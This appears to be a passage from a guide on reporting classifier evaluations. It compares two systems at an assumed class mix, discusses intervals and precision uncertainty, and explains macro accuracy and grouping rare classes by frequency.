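> We rank the systems by accuracy at a mix of 60% A, 25% B and 15% C, because we expect this mix in use and consider all errors equally serious. At that mix, Y is 7.8 points more accurate than X. X is more accurate on the evaluation set, where 90% of items are A, but no more accurate there than always answering A. If B and C keep the same ratio as in the evaluation set, Y is the better choice unless A makes up more than about 75% of items. The recalls on C are based on 20 items.

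A real paper should also give an interval for the 7.8-point difference, which requires the item-by-item predictions. From the confusion matrices alone, we can say only that the difference is between 2.1 and 3.6 standard errors. The intervals in the table also assume that the items are independent, which the developers should confirm.

In the precision row for C, X looks almost as good as Y, but X's figure is much less certain because it depends on X's recall on C, which is based on four correct answers. If the developers report precisions without intervals, readers are likely to overrate X.

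For a different purpose, the headline metric would change but the rows after it would stay the same. The headline would be normalised expected cost if some errors were worse than others, or macro accuracy if the developers couldn't predict the class mix and cared equally about every class. Overall accuracy would be enough if the evaluation set were a random sample of the cases the classifier will be used on.

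#### Reports with many classes

A table of recalls becomes hard to read once it covers a few dozen classes. The usual remedy is to sort the classes by number of training examples, split them into common, middling and rare groups, and report the mean recall of each group. Developers should set the boundaries before they see the results, because moving a few classes between groups can change the means. They should also report the number of classes and test items in each group.

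Grouping rare classes gives a more precise estimate of their average recall. The recall of a single class with five test items can have a standard error of 0.22, but the mean over 100 such classes has a standard error of at most about 0.022. Opitz also suggests reporting a measure of how much scores vary between classes, such as the standard deviation. For X and Y, the standard deviations of the class recalls are 0.31 and 0.06.

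Macro accuracy is the mean of the group figures, weighted by the number of classes in each group, so readers can check one against the other. With three groups containing equal numbers of classes, a macro accuracy of 0.60 could come from recalls of 0.80 on common classes, 0.60 on moderately common ones and 0.40 on rare ones, or from 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58. The first system has probably learned much less about the rare classes than the common ones, and a developer could try to improve it by collecting more examples of the rare classes or adjusting its decision rule. The second is about equally weak on all three groups, so extra examples of the rare classes alone are unlikely to help much.
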